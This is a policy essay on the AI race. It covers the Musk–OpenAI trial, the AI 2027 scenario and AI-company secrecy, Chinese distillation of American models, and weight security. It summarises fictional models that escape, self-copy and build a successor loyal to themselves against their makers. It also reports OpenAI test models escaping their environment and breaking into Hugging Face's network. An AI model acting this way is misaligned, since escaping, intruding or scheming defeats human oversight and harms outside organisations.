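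Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman defended the change of structure as the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers said the company needed the new structure to compete with DeepMind. Fear of DeepMind had also justified making OpenAI a nonprofit in 2015, and the change gave up much of what had made OpenAI different from DeepMind.

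On May 18, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-member jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict form covered only the time limits, so the court made no finding on whether the founders had broken their promises or which of them had wanted sole control. Musk said he would appeal.

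### How the belief helped to create the race

OpenAI's founding is strong evidence that belief in a winner-take-all race can bring a new competitor into it. The founders said privately at the time that this belief motivated them, and they spent money and changed jobs because of it. Google and Facebook were already investing heavily in AI, and some of OpenAI's researchers would probably have worked on similar systems elsewhere, so the belief did not create the whole race. But OpenAI added a well-funded laboratory explicitly trying to build AGI before Google did.

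More competitors followed when the founders and their colleagues fell out. Seven former OpenAI leaders formed Anthropic, and Musk started xAI in 2023. During the trial, the judge remarked that Musk was "creating a company that is in the exact same space" despite the risks he described (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*).

None of this shows that the first company to build AGI would win everything. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who testified for Musk, told the court that such a company would have a very big advantage and an increasing lead. That was a forecast, and the founders' own forecasts are a reason to treat it with caution. In July 2017 Sutskever expected AI to solve robotics completely within three years, and thought that less than $10 billion of hardware would eventually be enough for AGI. Anthropic now spends nearly that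 much on computing in a quarter. In December 2018 Musk put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant beside Google, without a dramatic change, at "0%. Not 1%."

OpenAI did change dramatically by raising billions of dollars, and in November 2026 its best model ranked above Google's newest. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain alone had once had more than 150 times as many graphics processors as OpenAI, but that hardware lead did not prove permanent. This counts against the founders' belief that Google was already almost impossible to catch, but not against the claim that a lead would become permanent later, during an intelligence explosion.

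The founders' fear of an AGI dictatorship also made one less likely, because it led them to enter the race and shorten Google's lead. Theodore Hall had similarly tried to shorten America's lead by giving away the secrets of the bomb. But a shorter lead also means less time for safety work, as Bostrom had warned. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reports Russell's testimony that someone at Google DeepMind had expressed concerns very similar to OpenAI's, and that they too felt they were in a race they couldn't pull out of.

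## AI 2027 and the secrecy of AI companies

In 2016 OpenAI's founders privately agreed that the company should share less of its research as AGI came closer. Step 4 of the argument is that a company close to superintelligence would go further and hide the system itself. The best-known account of how this might happen is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland and three others after about 25 tabletop exercises. They call it a prediction but hope it does not come true.

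The scenario follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its invented Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain's other competitors start out three to nine months behind.

### The story up to October 2027

In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain hides little at first. Early in 2026 it uses a model called Agent-1 to speed up its research on algorithms by 50 percent, and it starts selling Agent-1 once competitors have matched its previous product.

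In the AI 2027 scenario, the secrecy begins in January 2027 with Agent-2, a model that triples the pace of AI research at the company OpenBrain. The safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to escape, copy itself and survive without human help. OpenBrain gives this danger as its reason for not releasing the model, but it mainly wants to use Agent-2 for its own research. Only about 200 employees and 50 government officials know what the model can do, and this group includes Chinese spies.

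In February OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the White House and the Pentagon, because the executive branch is the only body that could still stop the company. China then steals the weights. The president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage, and adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team.

By the spring OpenBrain has Agent-3, and 200,000 copies of it write the company's code. Everyone who works on the models now needs a security clearance, and the company fires some employees who worry about AI safety because they might talk to outsiders. Britain's AI safety institute knows nothing about Agent-3. OpenBrain had promised to share its models with the institute before deploying them, but it counts only release to customers as deployment.

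In July, OpenBrain's American competitors release models almost as good as the one OpenBrain had in January. In response, OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and sells a smaller model, Agent-3-mini. It keeps the full Agent-3, and later Agent-4, for itself.

| Month in 2027 | Best model inside OpenBrain | Best model it sells | Pace of its research on algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Agent-2 | Agent-1 | 3 times normal |
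| March | Agent-3 | Agent-1 | 4 times |
| July | Agent-3 | Agent-3-mini | 10 to 25 times |
| September | Agent-4 | Agent-3-mini | 50 times |

At 50 times the normal pace, OpenBrain makes about a year of algorithmic progress every week. A two-month delay in telling the public would then conceal more than eight years of progress.

In October someone leaks a memo to The New York Times with evidence that Agent-4 is working against its makers. Congress issues subpoenas, and allied governments are furious. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company executives and officials, which has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is two months behind.

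AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, has two endings, and the committee splits 6–4 in both. In one, it votes to continue. Agent-4 then designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, and within months people have lost their last realistic chance of controlling their future.

In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down, and researchers replace Agent-4 with safer models. The president merges the leading American projects into OpenBrain, and the committee grows to between 10 and 20 executives and officials, including the president. Nobody can change the AI's basic instructions without the committee's approval. The committee lets the 2028 election go ahead fairly, partly out of principle and partly because some members might otherwise go to the press. The AI Futures Project doubts that this arrangement could last. The committee would eventually have to give its power to democratic institutions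 or use the AI to end democracy, and by then the public might have no say in the choice.

In both endings, the secrecy is supposed to keep out China but fails, because China has spies inside OpenBrain from the start. The secrecy does work against Congress, the public and America's allies for about nine months, long enough for a small group to make decisions that nobody else can reverse. So the scenario reaches step 5 even though step 4 has largely failed in its purpose.

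### What the authors have revised

The title has caused some confusion. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in *AI 2027* that the authors' median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, complained that newspapers had misreported their later changes of mind.

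Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later and then earlier again. At the end of 2025, his median forecast was late 2029 for an AI so good at programming that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. By April 2026, his median was mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) compared the *AI 2027* scenario with actual events. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. If it continued at 75 percent, the programming milestone would arrive in mid-2027, only a few months later than in the scenario. They considered the section on China less accurate, because it has China merging its leading AI projects in mid-2026 and they had seen no sign of this. They had also overestimated public attention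 to AI, at least on the survey measure they had chosen. Their new model allows time for retraining AI systems whenever somebody finds a better algorithm, which makes a very fast takeoff less likely.

The size of the lead matters more for secrecy than the date. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026) rewrites the story with two American competitors only one month behind OpenBrain, because several companies seemed to be competing for first place at the start of 2026. That matches the real race better, and it makes a long secret harder to keep. In AI 2027, OpenBrain can keep Agent-2 off the market for months because nobody else sells anything as good. A company with a one-month lead would soon lose customers if it did the same.

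### Kokotajlo's case for expecting secrecy

Soon after the scenario, the AI Futures Project also published an essay by Kokotajlo on training AGI in secret. He guesses that companies usually announce a new frontier ability three to nine months after it first exists. They need some of that time to test a model before they sell it. But Kokotajlo expects the leaders of an AGI project to prolong the delay because they fear a backlash, their competitors and a shutdown.

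Fear of competitors is the weakest of these motives by Kokotajlo's own account. He used to think announcing progress would make rivals speed up. He now thinks they will go about as fast as they can regardless, and that the Chinese government will find out anyway. A company's leaders might still hide their progress from rivals, but they would gain little by it. They could gain a lot by hiding it from the public and Congress, who might not find out on their own and could stop the project if they did.

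Kokotajlo expects the company to tell the president, even if its leaders want power for themselves. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already knew about it and had agreed to keep it from China would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor.

A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the AI was trustworthy, and an equally small group would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo compares this to the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that the first atomic test would set the atmosphere on fire, then did the calculations and concluded that it was safe. He expects equally serious arguments inside an AGI project, with fewer calculations and more speculation. The White House would hesitate to ask outside experts, because any of them might leak.

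The essay's most important claim is that automation makes secrets easier to keep. If AI does most of the research, a company can carry on with far fewer people in the know. Fewer than 0.1 percent of the Manhattan Project's employees passed on secrets. Suppose everyone who knows about an AI project has a 0.1 percent chance of revealing it, independently of the others. With *n* people, the chance that at least one does so is

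1 − 0.999^*n*.

This is 95 percent for a company of 3,000, about OpenBrain's size, 22 percent for the 250 people who know about Agent-2, and about 4 percent for a team of three dozen.

The figure of 0.1 percent is probably too low for an AI company. An employee who talks to a journalist might lose a job and some shares, whereas an atomic spy risked execution. An employee who thinks the project could kill everyone also has a strong reason to talk. If each person has a 1 percent chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is 92 percent for the group of 250 and 30 percent for the three dozen. Automation still makes secrecy much easier, but only if the company cuts its staff that far.

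AI workers are easier to control than human ones. They do not socialize with people from other companies, and their owner can record everything they do, limit what each copy knows and erase its memory afterward. They could also help monitor the remaining human employees.

Kokotajlo once thought, as Bostrom did, that openness would make the race closer and reward whoever cut corners on safety. He also thought the best protection against a bad actor was for good people to build AGI first. He now believes that even good people would be tempted to abuse so much power, and he wants the public to know what the newest systems can do.

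One reader replied under the essay that disclosure would only change who ends up in charge. The reader argued that a president who was told everything would take over, and that even if the developers told the whole world, there would be no reliable way to turn the wishes of billions of people into instructions for an AI. An informed public can still be powerless, but it is much harder to take power from people who know what is happening, and Kokotajlo claims only that disclosure makes such a takeover less likely.

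### The cost of keeping a secret

AI companies have strong reasons to show what they can do, and revenue is the most obvious. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues write that the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The index is rising by about 15 points a year. If that relationship held, a company that always kept its best model back for *d* months would earn

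10^(−*d*/12)

of what it could have earned. That is 56 percent for a delay of three months, 32 percent for six and 18 percent for nine.

This calculation probably exaggerates the cost. Revenue has also grown because companies have bought more computers to serve customers, and buyers compare a model with others on sale, not with ones they have never seen. A company with a comfortable lead could sell its second-best model and still have the best product on the market, as OpenBrain does. But if competitors are only a month or two behind, a long delay could cost nearly as much as the formula estimates.

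Investors also want to see progress. Anthropic could hardly raise the money for its enormous computing bill if it kept its product secret. In November 2026, the company told prospective investors in an amended securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. That is close to what it would have to hide during a secret intelligence explosion. A government could fund the project instead, but then officials would have to know about it.

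Recruitment is another reason for openness, since talented researchers like to work on products people have heard of. Recruitment would matter less to a company whose AI could do the researchers' jobs.

Many employees of these companies already voice their concerns in public. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September and warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. It seems unlikely that all of these people would keep quiet about an intelligence explosion.

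But warnings like these are easier to give than to prove. If a researcher announced that an intelligence explosion had begun, many people would take it for hype because they have heard such claims before. To convince them, the researcher would need documents or records of what the model had done. In *AI 2027*, the leaked memo causes an uproar partly because it comes with test results.

Data centers are visible, but they might not reveal that an intelligence explosion has begun. In the scenario, OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of Agent-3 on 6 percent of its computing power and uses another 25 percent for experiments. Outsiders couldn't tell that 6 percent of the machines had started doing the research staff's work. A company would also have built most of its data centers before the intelligence explosion began, when other companies were building them too.

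Kokotajlo says his prediction could also fail if an AI had to learn from millions of conversations with customers to become an AGI, because its maker could not then train it in private. He doubts this will be necessary.

These costs make several years of secrecy very unlikely. Several months is much more plausible, because a company could live on its savings and the income from its older products for that long. A few months of secrecy would hardly matter in an ordinary industry, but an intelligence explosion might be over in that time.

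### What companies held back in 2026

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is the clearest evidence against Kokotajlo's prediction. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, said the model could qualify as AGI. OpenAI was selling it to the public that same week. In November, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Both companies presumably had commercial motives, since each was trying to keep up with its competitors.

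A company that releases models often may still have a better one it hasn't released. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain announces AGI by selling a model while it is already using a stronger one. A release also doesn't show how long the model had existed. In Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the policy analyst Dave Kasten points out that Anthropic had been using its Mythos model internally for about a month before the US government knew of it. Ordinary testing could easily explain the delay, so this is poor evidence of a plan to hide anything, but it suggests that the government depended on the company to tell it.

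OpenAI had planned to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it because it fell short in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons, since customers don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. Its head of safety explained the decision publicly, which is the opposite of what step 4 predicts.

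Some models went only to chosen users. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first in Artificial Analysis' rankings in October, most people could not yet use it. Google was restricting access to the model but not hiding its ability, which the published score showed. The federal government also restricts access, for security reasons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening EO 14409’s Approach to Frontier AI* explains that an executive order created a classified process for assessing what models can do in cyberspace, and a way to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Early access is meant to give defenders time to fix weaknesses before attackers get the same tools. But agencies run both processes internally, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a partner got in because it was important to defend or because it had friends in government.

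Anthropic had mixed motives for its redactions in METR's study. A company would want to keep its methods from other developers whether it was worried about a reckless race or about its profits.

One alarming case involved no deliberate secrecy. In July, OpenAI models undergoing an internal evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into another organization's network without being told to, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). That organization was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A letter from the Office of Senator Banks (2026) adds that OpenAI did not realize its own agent was responsible until several days after Hugging Face detected the intrusion. Anthropic then reported that its models had accidentally gained access to systems at three outside organizations.

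So an AI workforce may be worse at keeping secrets than the argument for automated secrecy assumes. It won't gossip, but it might expose the project by breaking into someone else's computers. The July case also shows that a company may not know what its own models are doing. Disclosure rules cannot help with that, because a company can report only what it has noticed.

### The cryptography findings

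The events of early December 2026 look more like step 4. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that an internal Claude model had found the results. Anthropic therefore published the model's discoveries without releasing the model.

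Anthropic and OpenAI had also found weaknesses in cryptography, which they reported to the government but did not publish. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help people develop new attacks. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies' statement on December 5 did not announce a pause.

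Security is a good enough reason to withhold the details. Publishing a weakness before others can repair it gives criminals a head start, so computer security researchers often wait. But the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. If only a small team under its influence understood a weakness, the United States could use it against other countries until they learned of it. The public record does not show whether the agency wanted this, and the request to withhold the details would make sense for either purpose.

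As in Kokotajlo's essay, the two companies took their discovery to the executive branch, while the public learned only that it existed. But the companies did issue a public statement about their findings, whereas in AI 2027 nobody outside OpenBrain's circle is supposed to know that Agent-2 is anything special.

In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favors careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, secrecy allows some time for repairs but gives no lasting advantage. Two competing companies both had findings to withhold, which supports her argument.

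Safety, security or commerce can explain everything AI companies are known to have held back in 2026. There is no good evidence that any of them hid a model to seize power. That is somewhat reassuring about the people involved, but less so about the outcome. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's leaders do not begin with a plan to rule the world. They keep their best model for research because it is useful, and later find themselves with enormous power.

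### What outsiders can see

People outside an AI company can test the models it sells, read its papers and safety reports, estimate its spending and count its data centers. They usually cannot find out how good its best internal model is, or how much of the company's research that model does.

Even well-informed estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers vary widely. Lifland and colleagues needed a figure for the leading companies to make their forecasts. A METR study had found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated a speed-up of about 4 times on average. Kokotajlo settled on 2 times. With estimates this far apart, outsiders will have trouble noticing the start of an intelligence explosion.

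METR's assessment of Anthropic in October was far better evidence, because METR's staff could examine internal data. But they needed Anthropic's permission to do so, and Anthropic decided what they could publish.

American disclosure rules mostly apply when a company releases a model, so a company can avoid most of them for as long as it keeps the model to itself. The voluntary federal review lets the government examine a new model for up to 30 days before release. Kasten called the period a "reasonable compromise" but thought it more important to know what the government would learn about powerful models in internal use. In *AI 2027*, the same gap in disclosure leaves Britain uninformed.

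California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The act also protects certain employees who report serious dangers. But the developers carry out the assessments themselves, so the summaries give the state only the developers' view of the risks. The state does not have to publish the summaries.

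Congress has considered broader rules. Hashim thought in June that the best AI bill so far would probably fail because of Washington's dysfunction. By September, Semafor was reporting that support for a bipartisan Senate bill was growing behind the scenes. OpenAI says it wants more oversight too. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls for institutions that can evaluate frontier AI and keep policymakers informed, and says that no single laboratory should decide the pace of innovation. It is easier to support visibility in general than to agree to publish something a competitor could use.

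Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that companies publish information about how far they have automated their own research. Kokotajlo's essay goes further, proposing that once a company's models passed certain scores, it would have to publish the best results of its internal models and keep them up to date. The company would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use, publish its reasons for thinking the models safe, and let employees criticize those reasons without asking permission.

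Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest allowing companies to use a model for AI research only if they finished training it some time earlier, perhaps nine months. Companies would then have good reason to sell the model in the meantime. This would reverse the usual order, since the public would probably see a model before it started helping to build its successor. The rule would work only if inspectors could check what models were doing inside the company.

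The main objection is that this openness would help foreign rivals. *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that the government has a critical interest in both protecting AI companies' secrets and monitoring what they build, and that it can do both at once. That seems right for most of what Kokotajlo wants published. A rival could learn from a test score how far ahead the company is, but not how it got there, because the weights and training methods would stay secret.

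Publishing scores could still do some harm, since a rival that learned how far behind it was might try harder to steal the model or sabotage the project. Kokotajlo thinks this risk is small because China's spies will already know how far behind China is. How right he is depends on how much rivals can already steal.

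## The copying and theft of American AI models

Rivals of an American AI company can distill its models by training their own models on the answers, learn its research ideas by breaking into its computers or hiring its staff, or steal the model weights. Chinese companies appear to be distilling American models on a huge scale. At least one person who stole AI secrets has stood trial, but no theft of a frontier model's weights appears to be publicly known.

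### The September 2026 advisory

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency) accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies wrote that since at least late 2024 the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, in millions of exchanges.

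| Company | Period | American models | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT | Qwen |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT | Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Claude, GPT | Its own models |

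Some details in the advisory look wrong. The list for DeepSeek includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, after the period the agencies give and about eight months after DeepSeek released R1. The list for Moonshot includes a small OpenAI model whose weights anyone may download. These oddities are a reason not to rely on every line of the advisory, but they do not undermine its main accusation, which Anthropic and OpenAI have also made.

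Anthropic has given the most precise figures. In February 2026 it said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges, according to Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. By September it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges that it linked to Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The September count is about 12 times the February one, but it covers a different set of companies, and Anthropic may have become better at detecting such exchanges.

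It is debatable whether this counts as theft. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation is not illegal. AI companies routinely distill their own large models to make cheaper ones, and academics distill other people's models. The Chinese companies allegedly broke the American companies' terms of service, which forbid customers to train competing models. Toner, who now runs CSET, thinks that recreating a competitor's training data through distillation could count as taking a trade secret by improper means.

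China replied the next day. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce said the allegations had no basis in fact or law and called distillation a common practice through which models learn from one another. It added that American companies had distilled Chinese models extensively and had said so in their own research reports. Arguing that distillation is common makes the ministry's denial less convincing. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies, but it also offered talks. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, credited China's progress to self-reliance and said she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). Four of the companies did not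 immediately answer the Associated Press's questions, according to its *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

The agencies say the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than that the government ordered the campaigns. The difference matters for step 3, in which rivals steal because they fear domination by whoever builds superintelligence. A Chinese company would have good commercial reasons to distill American models even without that fear. The campaigns are therefore strong evidence that rivals will copy what they can, but only weak evidence about their motives.

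### What distillation is worth

According to the advisory, distillation is the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' work rather than a supplement to it. Toner had told senators in April that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason the Chinese companies keep up. She warned against assuming that Chinese advances rest only on theft. A developer cannot steal a whole model by collecting its answers. It can train its own model on those answers, and so speed up or skip some stages of development, but it still needs chips, engineers and ideas.

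Some of the best evidence comes from DeepSeek. The News International reported that in October 2026 the company's researchers estimated internally that it was roughly three to six months behind the best American models, and that the lag could grow to nine months if it lost all access to distillation. By that estimate, distillation cuts a nine-month lead by between a third and two-thirds. These fractions are rough, since they come from a secondhand account of an internal guess, but they suggest that both the agencies and Toner were partly right.

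Z.AI planned to release a new flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better American safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had called distillation a fragile foundation for an AI industry. The delay partly supports his view, but Z.AI released a smaller new model that week and said it matched the performance of much larger ones.

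Estimates of the whole American lead vary:

- Mahmood (2026), in testimony to a House committee, cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023.
- CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's own technical paper, which puts its V4 model three to six months behind. CFR adds that the true gap may be widening because American companies use AI to speed up their research.
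- DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July that China was 6 to 18 months behind, mainly for lack of computing power, according to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*.
- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference in performance at about 3 percent, the lowest on record.

The last figure is hard to compare with the others because a 3 percent difference in scores could take weeks or a year to close.

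A rival can distill only a model it can query. If an American company kept its best model to itself for nine months, a rival three to six months behind the models on sale would be 12 to 15 months behind the best one. Distillation alone would not take a rival past the model it copies, but a company that distills can also do its own research. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, therefore went too far when he said in September, according to AP, that because the Chinese distill American models "they can never get ahead of us". Distillation also could not break the monopoly in step 5, because a builder working in secret would not be selling access.

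A company that sells access has to tell copiers from customers. Anthropic has restricted users' ability to edit a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). The security agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This could spoil a rival's training data, but a customer whom the company wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it.

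### Spies and research ideas

A research idea may be the easiest thing to steal. Toner points out that an important training secret can often be written in a few sentences, perhaps only one. A hacker could find it in a company's internal messages, and researchers take such secrets with them when they change jobs. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology.

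In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer also known as Leon Ding, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken more than 2,000 pages of confidential material while secretly building a business in China. Much of the material concerned the design of Google's AI chips, and those designs would be of limited use to anyone without access to an advanced chip factory.

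At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on emerging threats on July 21, 2026, several former officials warned that agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal AI technology. Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security for President George W. Bush, said that China's main intelligence service would now be "looking at frontier model companies", according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said that years of concentrating on terrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spies. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Joe Biden on AI, expected AI to change how agencies detect human spies as well as hackers.

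In separate testimony to the same committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith observed that today's laboratories are not hidden in the New Mexico desert, as Los Alamos was. Their employees travel, publish, change jobs and work with outside contractors. All this makes espionage likely, but in these accounts the witnesses described the laboratories as tempting targets and did not report a newly discovered spy.

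Nobody has a good estimate of how many months a stolen idea saves, but Kokotajlo's model of hoarding gives some sense of the stakes. In the example with ten projects, the leader could use 57 innovations and each rival 50. A rival that stole the leader's 12 secrets would have 62, five more than the leader, because it would also have five secrets of its own. The thief would still have to train a model with what it had learned, which takes months and a great many chips.

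### Model weights and RAND's five levels

As Toner explains, a thief who takes a model's weights gets its abilities without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars needed to train it. The thief can also modify the model, which could include removing its safeguards. The leader immediately loses its advantage in models and keeps only its computing power and the skill of its staff. Unlike distillation, stealing the weights works on a model the company has never sold.

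The weights of a leading model probably fill several terabytes, which would make them difficult to copy unnoticed, but their size is not much protection by itself. A few weeks before Toner testified, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to American AI laboratories.

Toner's list of known thefts includes ideas, chip designs and training data, but no weights. Feith mentions a stolen frontier model only in an imagined war over Taiwan. Their silence is weak evidence that no weights have been stolen, because a state that had stolen them would want to hide it, and the officials who ran the Manhattan Project were wrongly confident that their secrets were safe. The distillation campaigns are better evidence, because a company would have little reason to send millions of questions to Claude if it had its own copy. But a government agency could still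 have stolen the weights and not shared them with the country's companies.

In 2024 the research organization RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues that set out five levels of security. Each level describes the attackers a company could probably stop:

1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers looking for an easy opportunity;
3. criminal gangs and the company's own insiders;
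4. ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies;
5. the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

Only the top of the scale matters in a race to superintelligence, because a state that believed steps 1 and 2 would make the theft its highest priority. According to Toner, RAND found that companies could make many improvements immediately, but resisting the more sophisticated attackers would take large investments over a longer period.

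Testimony from 2026 suggests that the companies are still well short of level 5. Feith told Congress that they face states with capabilities and intelligence "that no private company can match", and he wants the government to share classified warnings and help vet employees. Level 3 requires a company to reliably stop insiders, and Ding's thefts in 2022 and 2023 show that Google could not do so then, although a company may well guard its weights more closely than its documents. This evidence is indirect, and a company's real level might become clear only after an attack.

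### A thief with fewer chips

The usual reply is that a thief with fewer chips would soon fall behind again. China is short of chips. Feith says the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as China's best, and cites an IFP estimate that the Chinese company Huawei may produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States this year.

Chinese companies have made up part of the difference by renting American chips in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses for access to overseas clusters equivalent to about 750 or more of Nvidia's H100 chips. Moonshot recently canceled a $150 million deal for chips in an Indonesian data center, The News International reports. If Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months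 to a year or more, according to The Business Times.

A simple calculation shows how fast a thief might fall behind. Suppose AI does most of the research, so that computing power determines how much research a project can do. If the thief has a fraction *c* of the leader's computing power, it progresses at *c*^*λ* times the leader's speed, where *λ* is again a measure of how much extra research adds to progress. After *t* months the thief is behind by

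*t* × (1 − *c*^*λ*)

months of the leader's progress.

| Thief's share of the leader's computing power | Months behind after a year, *λ* = 1 | Months behind after a year, *λ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 6 | 3.5 |
| 10 percent | 10.8 | 8.2 |
| 2 percent | 11.8 | 10.3 |

So the reply is right about the race to build the next model. With a tenth of the leader's computing power and the more favorable value of *λ*, a thief would have to steal a new model about every four months to stay within three months of the leader. If the leader's research were accelerating, being three months behind would mean a larger difference in ability.

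The 2 percent row probably understates China's strength, because it leaves out the chips that Chinese companies have bought, rented or smuggled. The American total is also divided among several competing companies, so a Chinese project with most of China's chips might not be so far behind any one of them.

It also takes far less computing power to use a model than to overtake its maker. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 on 6 percent of its computing power. A thief with 2 percent as much computing power as OpenBrain could run about 67,000. Those copies could write software, look for weaknesses in other countries' networks and help defend the thief's own. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that domination requires a wide gap, a rival with last year's best model may be safe for some time. It would be less safe if a single new ability were enough to win, or if its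 stolen model were several months old in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

### Better security and the incentive to race

Good security makes it more valuable to be first. Suppose sole possession of superintelligence is worth 100, in any unit, and sharing it with a thief is worth 20 to each side. Let *s* be the chance that the loser of the race manages to steal the system. The winner can expect 100 × (1 − *s*) + 20 × *s*, and the loser 20 × *s*. The difference between winning and losing is

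100 × (1 − *s*).

If *s* is three-quarters, winning is worth 25 more than losing. If better security cuts *s* to one-quarter, winning is worth 75 more, so the incentive to be first triples even though nobody's technology has improved. A government that had expected to copy the winner would then have reason to fund its own crash program.

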